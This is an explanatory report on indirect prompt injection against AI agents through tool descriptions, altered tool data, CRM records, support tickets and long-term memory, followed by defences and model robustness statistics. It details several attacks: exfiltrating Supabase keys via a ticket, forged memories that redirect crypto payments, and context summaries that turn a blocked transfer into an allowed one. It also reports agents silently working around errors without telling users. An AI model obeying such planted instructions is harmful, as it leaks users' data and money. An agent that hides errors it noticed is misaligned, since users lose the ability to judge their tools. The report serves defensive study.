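Other evidence of real attacks is thin. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined suspicious descriptions in a public directory of MCP servers and identified six cases. Four were demonstrations by people studying the problem, and the other two could confuse an agent by accident. One description told the model to finish its task and then call a second tool, which marked an email as handled. A scanner that searched for commands would flag this instruction, though an honest developer could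 easily have written it to make two tools work together.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) evaluated seven applications and found that five didn't automatically check the tool descriptions they received. Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding agent, showed users every detail of a proposed call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. The same kind of display had hidden the stolen messages in the WhatsApp demonstration.

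The Model Context Protocol leaves applications to guard against misleading tool descriptions. gkanellopoulos's *Tool Metadata Poisoning* quotes the protocol's November 2025 specification, which tells applications to treat descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce this. The protocol's list of changes for the July 2026 version contains no requirement to check descriptions or to seek approval again when one changes. Applications can subscribe to notices that a server's tools have changed, but a dishonest server could simply not send them. An application would be safer if it compared each new list of tools with the one its user had approved.

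Servers can also attach annotations, short labels that mark a tool as read-only, for example, or as able to delete things. In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers warn that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Five proposals for new annotations were open at the time, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. None appears in the July list of changes.

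The maintainers also report that most applications treat a server as trustworthy once it is installed, which undermines the specification's rule about untrusted descriptions. The WhatsApp user had installed the malicious server, and the finance team in Microsoft's hypothetical example had approved its invoice tool, so an application that exempted trusted servers from the rule would have let both attacks through.

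### A financial adviser with altered data

A tool can also mislead an agent just by returning a wrong number. *Sell Me This Stock* (2026) replayed 23-turn conversations between users and a financial adviser, with eight different language models as the adviser. The agent looked up market data through tools and recommended stocks. Each conversation ran twice, once with the original data and once with altered data. With altered data, the agents gave advice that didn't match the user's stated tolerance for risk in 65–99% of turns, depending on the model, but the usual measure of recommendation quality hardly changed.

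These figures come from the later version of the study, which covers 1,840 turns with altered data. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version, covers seven models and 1,563 turns and describes the method in more detail. At each turn, the agent read a real user's message and picked three to five of ten large American companies, including Procter & Gamble and Tesla. Each company had a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). The researchers changed these scores and slanted the news headlines.

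They measured quality with a standard score that compares the agent's ranking with experts' rankings, gives most weight to the top places, and has a maximum of 1. The earlier version gives these results for each model:

| Model | Quality, original data | Quality, altered data | Turns with unsuitable advice, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 | 0.632 | 64.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.656 | 0.673 | 67.8% |
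| Qwen3-32B | 0.692 | 0.700 | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.651 | 0.707 | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 88.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.723 | 92.6% |

The quality score even rose for four of the seven models. It measures how relevant a stock is in general, regardless of the customer, so a risky stock can score as well as a safe one. A company that monitored only this score would see nothing wrong. When Wu and colleagues added a penalty for unsuitable stocks, the agents' scores with altered data fell to 51–74% of their scores with the original data.

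The rates of unsuitable advice make the attack look more powerful than it was, because the agents also gave unsuitable advice in 46–78% of turns with the original data. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to users who called themselves cautious but preferred riskier stocks. The method of counting contributed as well, since a single unsuitable stock was enough to fail a turn. If four of the ten companies were too risky for a user, an agent that picked four at random would fail about 93% of the time:

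```
1 − C(6,4) / C(10,4)  =  1 − 15/210  ≈  0.93
```

The advice was unsuitable 65–99% of the time, but much of it would have been unsuitable without an attack. The altered data still made the advice worse for all seven models, according to a measure that also counts how far each stock exceeded the user's limit.

The evidence that slanted headlines mislead agents is weaker. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Wu and colleagues changed only the headlines and left the numbers intact. The recommendations differed from those in the original session by 0.176 on the study's scale, compared with 0.384 for the full attack. They treat this as a significant effect that no check on the numbers would catch. However, when they ran commercially hosted models twice on the original data, the recommendations differed by 0.174–0.230. The headlines may therefore have added little to the ordinary variation between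 runs.

*Sell Me This Stock* found that agents rarely questioned what they read. When they cited a risk score, they repeated the exact altered value 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed a problem in about 2% of turns but did not change its recommendations. It was a better writer than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but gave more misleading advice, describing high-risk stocks in reassuring language 69% of the time, compared with 14% for Qwen.

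Prompting an agent to check its own work failed because the agent checked against the same altered data. The researchers then had a frontier model compare the data with what it had learned in training. This check flagged the tampering in 99–100% of turns, but the advice was no more suitable overall. Besides a warning, the agents evidently needed a correct figure to use in place of the wrong one, or a separate program that could reject an unsuitable stock. The researchers recommend a suitability check that uses a data source the agent can't influence.

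### One wrong result among honest ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) reports much more favourable results. The researchers started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tool results. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged.

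Recovery depended more on the model than on the kind of alteration. GPT-4.1 (2025) recovered 94–98% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B (2024) recovered 71–78% of the time.

The two studies gave their agents very different chances to recover:

| | Financial adviser | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tool results | At every turn | One per run |
| Later tool results | Also altered | Honest |
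| Performance before the alteration | Unsuitable advice in 46–78% of turns | Every run correct |
| What counted as failure | Any unsuitable stock in a turn | A wrong final answer |

The most important difference is probably whether accurate evidence followed the false data. An agent that reads a false statement about a film director can find the right name in the next article, but the financial adviser had only one source of risk scores, and that source was wrong every time. When the researchers altered only the current turn's data and kept the adviser's memory clean, they still saw 95% of the violations. Each recommendation depended mainly on the data the agent had just read, so accurate data at the next turn would probably have undone most of the damage.

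The Wikipedia study also made recovery easier in other ways. It started from successful runs, which left out questions that the agents found too hard. The models may have known some answers from training, since HotpotQA dates from 2018. Some of the altered results were missing or obviously irrelevant, which the agents often noticed. They usually missed wrong evidence that was fluently written, which is what a competent attacker would supply.

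A wrong tool result can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. In *ToolGate* (2026), agents answering questions about images had to give an answer before and after each tool call. When the first answer was correct and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). Those tool errors were ordinary mistakes, and leading models gave up correct answers more often when Yang and colleagues deliberately altered their search results.

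Agents told to trust their tools less would also miss some useful corrections. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's readiness to revise its answer can help when its initial guess is weak but mislead it when its answer is well supported. Most of the harm occurred when the model's answer was better supported than the tool's was likely to be. An agent would therefore need to judge on each call whether it or the tool was more likely to be right.

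An agent can recover from an error without telling the user about it. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, the agent acknowledged the earlier error in only about 33% of the judged runs. In 54.8%, it reached the correct answer without acknowledging the error, so users who saw the final answer would have had no reason to suspect the tool. If Maria's assistant silently works around a wrong price from her plumbing tool, she will keep the tool, and the assistant may have no second source the next time it looks up a price.

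## How do database records and stored memories mislead agents?

A company's database usually contains a lot of text that outsiders wrote, such as support tickets, quote requests from web forms, and customer reviews. Companies keep this text in the same systems as their invoices and staff notes so that employees can look everything up in one place. An agent that queries such a system receives a well-formed record from an internal source, but some of the fields may contain whatever an outsider chose to type.

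An agent's memory can make it even harder to tell that a claim came from an outsider, because the agent can save a claim from a stranger's email and weeks later read it as its own note.

### From a web form to an employee's agent

Suppose Maria wants a new boiler and fills in the enquiry form on a plumbing company's website. The website creates a lead, which is a record of a possible customer, in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system. Jonas, a salesperson, phones her and adds a remark. The next morning he asks an agent to go through the new leads and draft replies, and the agent's query returns this record:

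```json
{
  "lead_id": "L-20931",
  "created": "2026-11-30T10:02:00Z",
  "created_by": "website",
  "owner": "jonas",
  "name": "Maria Keller",
  "notes": "My boiler is 19 years old. Could you quote for a new one? Prefers mornings."
}
```

Nothing in the record is wrong, but it doesn't show that an anonymous visitor typed the name and most of the notes. That information disappeared in stages:

| Step | Known about the author at this point | What goes on to the next step |
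|---|---|---|
| Maria submits the form | An anonymous visitor typed everything | The text |
| The website stores the lead | The text came through a public form | The text, with "website" as its creator |
| Jonas adds his remark | Jonas edited the notes | One field with both people's words |
| The agent queries the CRM | Jonas is asking | A record from an internal system |

Many systems keep an edit history that shows who wrote what, but the agent can't use it unless the tool returns it. Access controls only determine who may read or change a record. Jonas may read every lead, so a lead with a hidden command passes the check as easily as Maria's.

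An outsider could also do harm by planting false information rather than instructions. A false note that a manager had agreed to a 40% discount might mislead an agent that drafts quotes, much as the invented sanitiser misled agents that queried the code graph. But the best-known demonstrations on commercial products all used injected instructions to steal data.

### A support ticket in a Supabase database

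Supabase provides databases and publishes an MCP server that lets agents query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that the security company General Analysis demonstrated on this setup. A business keeps its support tickets in a Supabase database, so any customer can write to it by filing a ticket. A developer asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest tickets, one of which contains the attacker's instructions. The agent can then read a private table of access keys and copy its contents into a new message on the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

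The attacker couldn't have queried the private table directly. Supabase supports row-level security, a set of rules that limit each user to certain rows, but the agent used an account with higher privileges. General Analysis wrote that this account bypasses the rules. Supabase disputes this in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), saying the rules remain fully enforced, but concedes that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because the rules restricted the customer but not the agent that read the customer's text.

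Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that can read private data, takes in text from outsiders, and can send data out. Attackers usually need the user to have connected several MCP servers to get all three, but here one server supplied them all. Willison points out that Supabase already recommended a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the keys into the ticket. The agent could still have read the keys, though, and could have sent them out by email if it had a second tool for that.

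Supabase had also tried to make the model ignore such instructions. It wrapped query results in warnings, tested them on weaker models that were easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. Supabase reports that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live records of real customers. In the same post, Supabase acknowledges that many people won't follow this advice because developers who build software mainly by prompting an AI often have no separate test database. Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through its MCP server. It still recommends read-only mode by default in its 2026 documentation.

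### Salesforce's public forms

Salesforce sells one of the most widely used CRM systems and Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with the CRM's data. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns entries in a public form into leads, as in Maria's case. On July 28, 2025, the security company Noma Security reported a flaw it named ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on and scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

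Anyone who could fill in the form could plant instructions in a lead, and the agent that later processed the lead had access to confidential CRM data. Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that attackers could have exploited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. A company spokesperson told the news site Salesforce Ben that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. This blocks one way to get the data out, but it doesn't stop an agent from obeying a planted instruction.

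That August, Salesforce also began requiring a person to confirm a series of Agentforce actions, such as updating a customer's contact details, cancelling an order or resetting a password. The notices in its *Security Advisories* cite prompt injection as the reason but don't mention ForcedLeak. Adding a comment to a support case also requires confirmation, and the Supabase attack used a similar comment to carry data out. All the listed actions change something, so an agent can still read a poisoned record without confirmation.

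In April 2026 the security company Capsule Security showed that attackers could still exploit Agentforce's public lead form. In this attack, called PipeLeak, anyone could submit the form without logging in, and the agent could return CRM lead data by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). A related flaw, ShareLeak, affected Microsoft's Copilot Studio, another platform for building agents. Text in a SharePoint form could trigger the agent's connected actions, sending customer data to an attacker's email address.

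Claw Times (2026), citing VentureBeat, reports that Microsoft's January 2026 patch for ShareLeak didn't fully prevent data from leaking. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now requires confirmation by default when an agent acts through email. The two Agentforce flaws illustrate the weakness of blocking one route for leaking data at a time, because Salesforce restricted web addresses in 2025 and the next attack used email.

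### Four routes into memory

In these cases the attacker's text stayed where the attacker had put it, in a ticket or a lead. With a memory system, the agent makes its own copy. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, define a memory system by three parts:

```
M = (S, W, R)
```

An agent's memory system has a store of saved entries, a process that writes new entries from the current context, and a process that retrieves entries for each new request. If an attacker gets a false entry into the store once, the system may retrieve it in any later session on a related subject, without further action by the attacker.

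Some entries state facts, such as a user's preferences, and others record how earlier tasks went. A third kind sets out procedures for the agent to follow, and Dash and colleagues consider these the most serious target because they directly control what the agent does. The study identifies four routes by which entries get written:

| Route | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
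| Explicit command | Text that tells the agent to remember something | That text |
| Standing policy | Material that seems to fit the developer's rule, such as "save relevant information" | The model's judgement |
| Compaction | The context fills up, or the session ends | The model's summary |
| Learned procedure | The agent completes a task in a way that looks reusable | The model's account of the steps |

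Maria can use the first route by asking her assistant to remember that she is away on Fridays, but a sentence in a newsletter may also cause the assistant to save a memory. The second route doesn't need anything that looks like a command. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network guide that falsely says it is standard procedure to enter one's password on an outside site. The agent may save this because it looks like useful knowledge.

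Most systems save whatever the model decides to save, without checking it first. A bad entry can become more entrenched in agents that refine their own procedures. If a harmful step runs without an error, the agent treats it as validated and may build later steps around it.

Early attacks assumed more powerful attackers. AgentPoison, from 2024, required direct access to the memory store and used optimised triggers to make the search return the planted entries. In 2025, Dong, Xu and colleagues introduced MINJA, an attack that plants entries through ordinary queries to the agent. Dash and colleagues assume a still weaker attacker, who can't talk to the agent and only writes material that it will read.

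They tested this on OpenClaw and Hermes, two agents with long-term memory, using 3,240 cases. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025. The researchers first checked whether the attacker's content had entered the memory, then opened a new session with a related question to see whether it influenced the agent. The second percentage for each agent covers only cases in which the first step succeeded:

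| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored / then influential | Hermes: stored / then influential |
|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
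| Harmful step in a learned procedure | not applicable | 58% / 62% |

An attack has to pass both steps. Multiplying the two rates and averaging over attack types gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the difference came from the software around it. Hermes saves memories more freely and puts them into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents are easier to poison in proportion to how freely they write and retrieve memories. Two agents are too few to show that the relationship is proportional, but the mechanism is plausible.

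Four filters designed for prompt injection caught only some of these attacks. The best, PromptArmor, detected 84% of attacks of the first three types in the table but only 43% of the rest, which look like ordinary facts, records or procedures. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory attacks helped little overall.

### False memories in a trading agent

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade and transfer cryptocurrency. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million. ElizaOS keeps one conversation history for all its users and platforms so that it can refer back to a group's earlier discussions.

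In March 2025, the researchers sent the agent a message on Discord. Most of it imitated an earlier conversation in which an administrator set a rule about where to send money and the agent agreed. It ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question, and ElizaOS saved the entire message. When a user on X later asked the agent to send a small amount to a particular address, it sent the money to the attacker's address instead. The transfer took place on a test network, so nobody lost real money.

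The attacker forged one message to look like several people's turns in a conversation, and the shared memory store exposed a different user to it. ElizaOS blocked many simpler injections, and a record of those attempts in the history could make it more resistant to identical ones. But neither the software nor the model checked who had written each line.

To measure the problem more systematically, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, which has 166 blockchain tasks and 685 attacks. The tasks include transferring tokens, trading them, and voting in organisations that run on a blockchain. They placed the same core instruction either in data the agent retrieved or in a false memory, a block of text made to look like a summary of past actions. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which date from 2024 and early 2025. All four followed the false memories more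 often. Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted nearly all the injections in retrieved data but followed 55.1% of the false memories.

That gap probably overstates the effect of memory itself. The ordinary injections used a well-known AgentDojo wrapper that addresses the user and the model by name and stresses the message's importance, while the false memories had a neutral introduction. Claude Sonnet 3.7 may have recognised the wrapper rather than the danger, as its sensitivity to wording in *MCPTox* suggests.

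CrAIBench also put the false memory directly into the context, so the 55.1% figure measures what happens after an attack has passed the writing and retrieval steps. Many of the attacks on OpenClaw failed at those steps.

Cautious system prompts made ordinary injections much less successful, but false memories often worked even when the prompt told the agent to ask for confirmation before any financial transaction. d'Oleire Uquillas explains in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit* that the agent would ask for permission with the attacker's address already filled in. The best of three detectors tested with GPT-4o missed about half of the false memories. Patlan and colleagues suggest that detectors look for commands, whereas false memories look like requests the agent has already handled.

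Further training worked much better on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct:

| Version | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.1% | 83.9% |
| Cautious system prompt | 55.4% | 83.9% |
| Trained on examples with false memories | 1.7% | 87.1% |

The training examples also included short reasoning that led to the right action. Without this reasoning, the attack success rate was about 8.3%. The test covered only 31 single-step tasks and 121 attacks of the kind the model was trained to handle. It did not measure how the model would handle longer tasks or an attacker who changed approach.

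### One planted text over many sessions

A false memory can keep causing harm as the agent moves on to other work. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed this process with a current model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and five open-source memory systems. They joined AgentDojo's tasks into 93 runs of 3 to 35 sessions each, with all the tasks in a run from one setting, such as banking or office work. They added one malicious instruction to one tool result in the first session, and everything after that was genuine. The table shows whether the instruction entered the memory, how often the system recalled it in later tasks, and how often the agent then did what the attacker wanted:

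| Memory system | Stored | Recalled in later tasks | Obeyed in later tasks | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, so most of the protection came after storage. Graphiti breaks its memories into facts about how things are related. In one banking run, it stored the planted text word for word, but the facts it returned left the instruction out. Mem0 extracts facts before it saves anything, which may explain why it stored the instruction less often. Letta's successes were concentrated in a few runs, which fits its design, since it shows the model a core memory in every session.

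When the researchers used another model to rewrite the planted text for each memory system, the share of affected runs rose for all five systems, to 71.0% with A-MEM and 30.1% with Graphiti. Someone watching the first session of a rewritten attack would often have seen nothing wrong. With Graphiti, for example, the agent carried out the attacker's goal during that session in only 4.3% of runs.

The instruction also spread, because an agent that acts on a false memory may save a record of the action, which creates a second entry with the same content. With A-MEM and the rewritten text, 63% of the later sessions that recalled the attack included at least one entry created this way. Deleting the original entry would therefore not have been enough to remove the instruction. Yang and colleagues also suggest that several matching entries can make an attacker's rule look like established practice.

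Starting with an empty memory made the attacks more effective. In another set of runs, the researchers first loaded about 48 ordinary conversations, then gave the agent tasks from several settings. The agent followed the planted instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But a low rate per task can add up over a long run. With Memora, the agent followed the instruction in at least one later task in 45.2% of these runs.

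### What a summary leaves out

Suppose Maria's assistant reads an email, apparently from the plumber, that gives new bank details, and notes that nobody has confirmed who sent it. Later in a long session, the context fills up and a model summarizes it. "An unconfirmed email gives a new account number for the plumber" can easily become "The plumber's new account number is" followed by the digits. The summary keeps the detail most likely to be useful but omits that it came from an unconfirmed email.

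Dash and colleagues found that the prompts for this kind of summary typically don't include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. The model keeps what seems important and tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an outsider who repeats a claim in several places makes the summary more likely to include it.

A defence that worked before can fail once the record of where a text came from is lost. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) studies Progent, which uses the user's request to decide which tool calls to allow. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and the agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the transfer because the user only asked a question. Then the context fills up and is summarised, and the summary lists the blocked transfer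 as unfinished work. Progent treats the summary as the user's request and allows the payment.

This happens because the software inserts the summary as a user message. Claude Code and Codex did this in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded, and the researchers found the same design in the code of eight other agent programs. They had altered Progent to draw up new permissions for each request. Its usual method fixes permissions at the start of a session, which avoids this failure but let the agent finish only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% for the altered version.

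False data survived summarising better than commands did. Leading models usually marked an injected instruction as suspicious in their summaries but rarely marked a false account number. In one test, the user had specified which account should receive the rent, and a planted notice listed a different account as plain information. Progent never allowed payment to the attacker's account when it worked from the user's own words, but when it worked from the summary, it allowed the payment in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions and 59% with another.

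Fei and colleagues also proved a limit on any system that has only the text to go on. Let p_L be the probability that the system allows an action based on a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it allows the same kind of action based on an attacker's record. Then

```
p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)
```

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text the system reads when the record was written by a legitimate source or an attacker, respectively. TV, the total variation distance, measures the difference between them, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If an attacker copies the format and typical values perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system accepts both equally often. A better summary or a more capable model can't overcome this limit, because the text doesn't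 contain the information needed to distinguish the records more reliably.

To prevent this, the researchers let the agent read the summary but gave the permission system only the user's original messages, authenticated on arrival and copied unchanged. No attack succeeded in 40 runs with this arrangement. It protects an account number that the user has stated. But if Maria tells her assistant to pay the plumber using the details in his email, her messages contain no account number, so the safety of the payment again depends on who really wrote the email.

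## Can models be taught to give outside content less authority?

A model that obeys a command in a newsletter is treating a stranger as someone entitled to give it orders. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to rank its sources by authority, or by marking outside text in the prompt. Hidden commands work much less often on the best current models than on those of 2023 and 2024. The size of the decline is uncertain because published success rates for these attacks on a single model, Claude Opus 5, range from 0% to about 80%.

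### Training a model to rank its sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's system message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and, last, tool results. They then built two kinds of training example.

In the first kind, the lower-ranked text fits the instructions above it. The researchers split a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, between ranks. The system message might ask for a poem, and the user might add the language and length. The target response met every condition. In the second kind, the lower-ranked text conflicts with the text above it, and the target was the response the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction.

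For tool results, the researchers used a blunter rule and treated every instruction as a conflict. Suppose Maria asks for a summary of this week's newsletters, and one of them contains a command to forward her invoices. The training target is the summary the model would have written if the command weren't there.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and it also became better at resisting attacks that the training hadn't covered, including jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since published rules with a similar ranking.

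Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, tool results, file attachments and quoted text, including anything in JSON, have no authority by default. The model should treat instructions in them as information, so a well-formed record has no more authority than a web page. But the developer or the user can delegate authority. If Maria asks her assistant to follow the steps in the plumber's email, it may follow them.

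Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models takes much the same position. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build products on it, and from users. It treats search results, documents and tool results only as inputs. If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take their presence into account when working out what the user wants, but shouldn't simply follow them. Claude should also judge how reliable each input is. It may reasonably trust an established programming tool, but should be more sceptical of a low-quality website.

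These documents set out how the companies want their models to behave. How often the models behave that way depends on their training and on who is trying to fool them.

### Marking outside text in the prompt

Developers who can't retrain a model can still tell it which words came from outside. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). The simplest puts a marker before and after the outside text. The second, datamarking, inserts a special character between the words, so the plumber's message might begin "Hello^Maria,^we^can^come". The third encodes the whole text, for example in base64, as a string of letters and digits that the model has to decode. In each case the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text.

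Marking only the start and end of outside content is the weakest method, because an attacker who learns or guesses the closing marker can insert it and add text that appears to be outside the marked area. Datamarking avoids this by marking every word. Encoding worked best, but only the more capable models could read the encoded text reliably. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to less than 2%.

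Spotlighting marks outside text, which restores a little of the provenance lost when software flattens the context into tokens. But the mark shows only that the text came from outside, and the model still has to act on that information.

### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), short for "structured queries", combines marking with training. It adapts the defense against SQL injection. A program puts the developer's instruction in one slot and the outside data in another, separated by reserved markers. It deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so outsiders can't insert their own.

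Separating the slots would be enough in a database, but a language model reads both as one sequence, so the researchers also had to train it to treat them differently. They started with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and taught them to follow only those in the instruction slot. In some training examples, the data slot contained an instruction borrowed from another example, and the target response ignored it. The trained models, which had about seven billion parameters each, resisted nearly all simple handwritten attacks. They did much worse against attacks that a program had optimised for the particular model.

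StruQ's training shows the model the right response. *SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) also shows it the wrong one. Each training example has an input with a planted instruction and two possible responses, one that carries out the real task and one that obeys the plant. Training then minimises this quantity:

```
L(θ) = − E [ log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) )
                  − β · log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]
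```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The input: a legitimate instruction, plus data that contains a planted one |
| y_w | The preferred response, which carries out the legitimate instruction |
| y_l | The rejected response, which obeys the planted instruction |
| π_θ(y \| x) | The probability that the model in training gives response y to input x; θ stands for its adjustable parameters |
| π_ref(y \| x) | The same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training |
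| β | A positive constant; a higher value lets the loss fall with less change from the frozen copy |
| σ | The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |
| E | The average over all training examples |

When training begins, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the model is twice as likely as before to give the preferred response to one input and a tenth as likely to give the rejected one. The expression inside σ is then 0.1 × (log 2 + log 10), or about 0.30, and the loss for that input falls to about 0.55. Further training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the logarithms of the two ratios. Nobody has to label the pairs by hand, because the planted instruction comes from another example whose correct answer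 is already known.

SecAlign reported success rates near zero for handwritten attacks and below 15% for strong optimised ones across five open-weight models. The earlier defences in its comparison let through more than four times as many optimised attacks. All three defences date from 2024 and were tested on models that no leading product still uses.

### Where robustness stands in late 2026

Syed and colleagues cite a baseline from 2024, when planted instructions misled an agent running on GPT-4 in about one in four of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases. More recent results come mostly from AI companies' own system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

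The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model that the security company Gray Swan tested with strong attacks. VentureBeat compares two settings for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. One is coding, and the other is a graphical interface, where the agent works with what is on a screen. Anthropic (2026) lists both settings under tests with adaptive attackers, who adjust their approach to the target. Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, and The Decoder reports how the two models did on Gray Swan's test for indirect prompt injection.

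| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
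| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% |

The two Gray Swan tests may differ in difficulty, so the drop from 33.6% to 2.0% isn't a fair measure of progress. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is a better measure because both models took the same test.

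Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it worked through a screen. One possible reason is that an agent using a screen must routinely follow on-screen prompts, such as a request to press a button to continue, so a planted prompt looks like part of its task. Opus 5 seems to have improved here. Its browser agents resisted the attacks in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, although even if the scenarios were independent, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

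OpenAI published comparable results in October with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍's summary for a Chinese financial news site, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on instruction hierarchy and GPT-6 Luna 99.79%. On indirect prompt injection they scored 97.13% and 95.80%, so they failed about 3% and 4% of the time. If the tests measure what their names suggest, a model can rank sources almost perfectly in a direct test and still follow some commands in outside content.

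Outside testers report higher rates. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* comes from a security company, not from the makers of the filter of the same name that Dash and colleagues tested on memory attacks. PromptArmor took professional tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark, and added attacks modelled on ones that its own researchers had found. The attackers' aims included stealing data and installing ransomware. These are some of the results, with five runs per case:

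| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

OpenAI's and xAI's models improved greatly from one version to the next, but the newer Kimi model did worse than its predecessor. General progress therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and developers have to work for it. PromptArmor sells security products and has an interest in showing that attacks work, but its results for the best models are in single digits, broadly in line with the companies' own. Because a leaderboard needs comparable tests for every model, it is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve by studying one of them.

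### How a small failure rate grows

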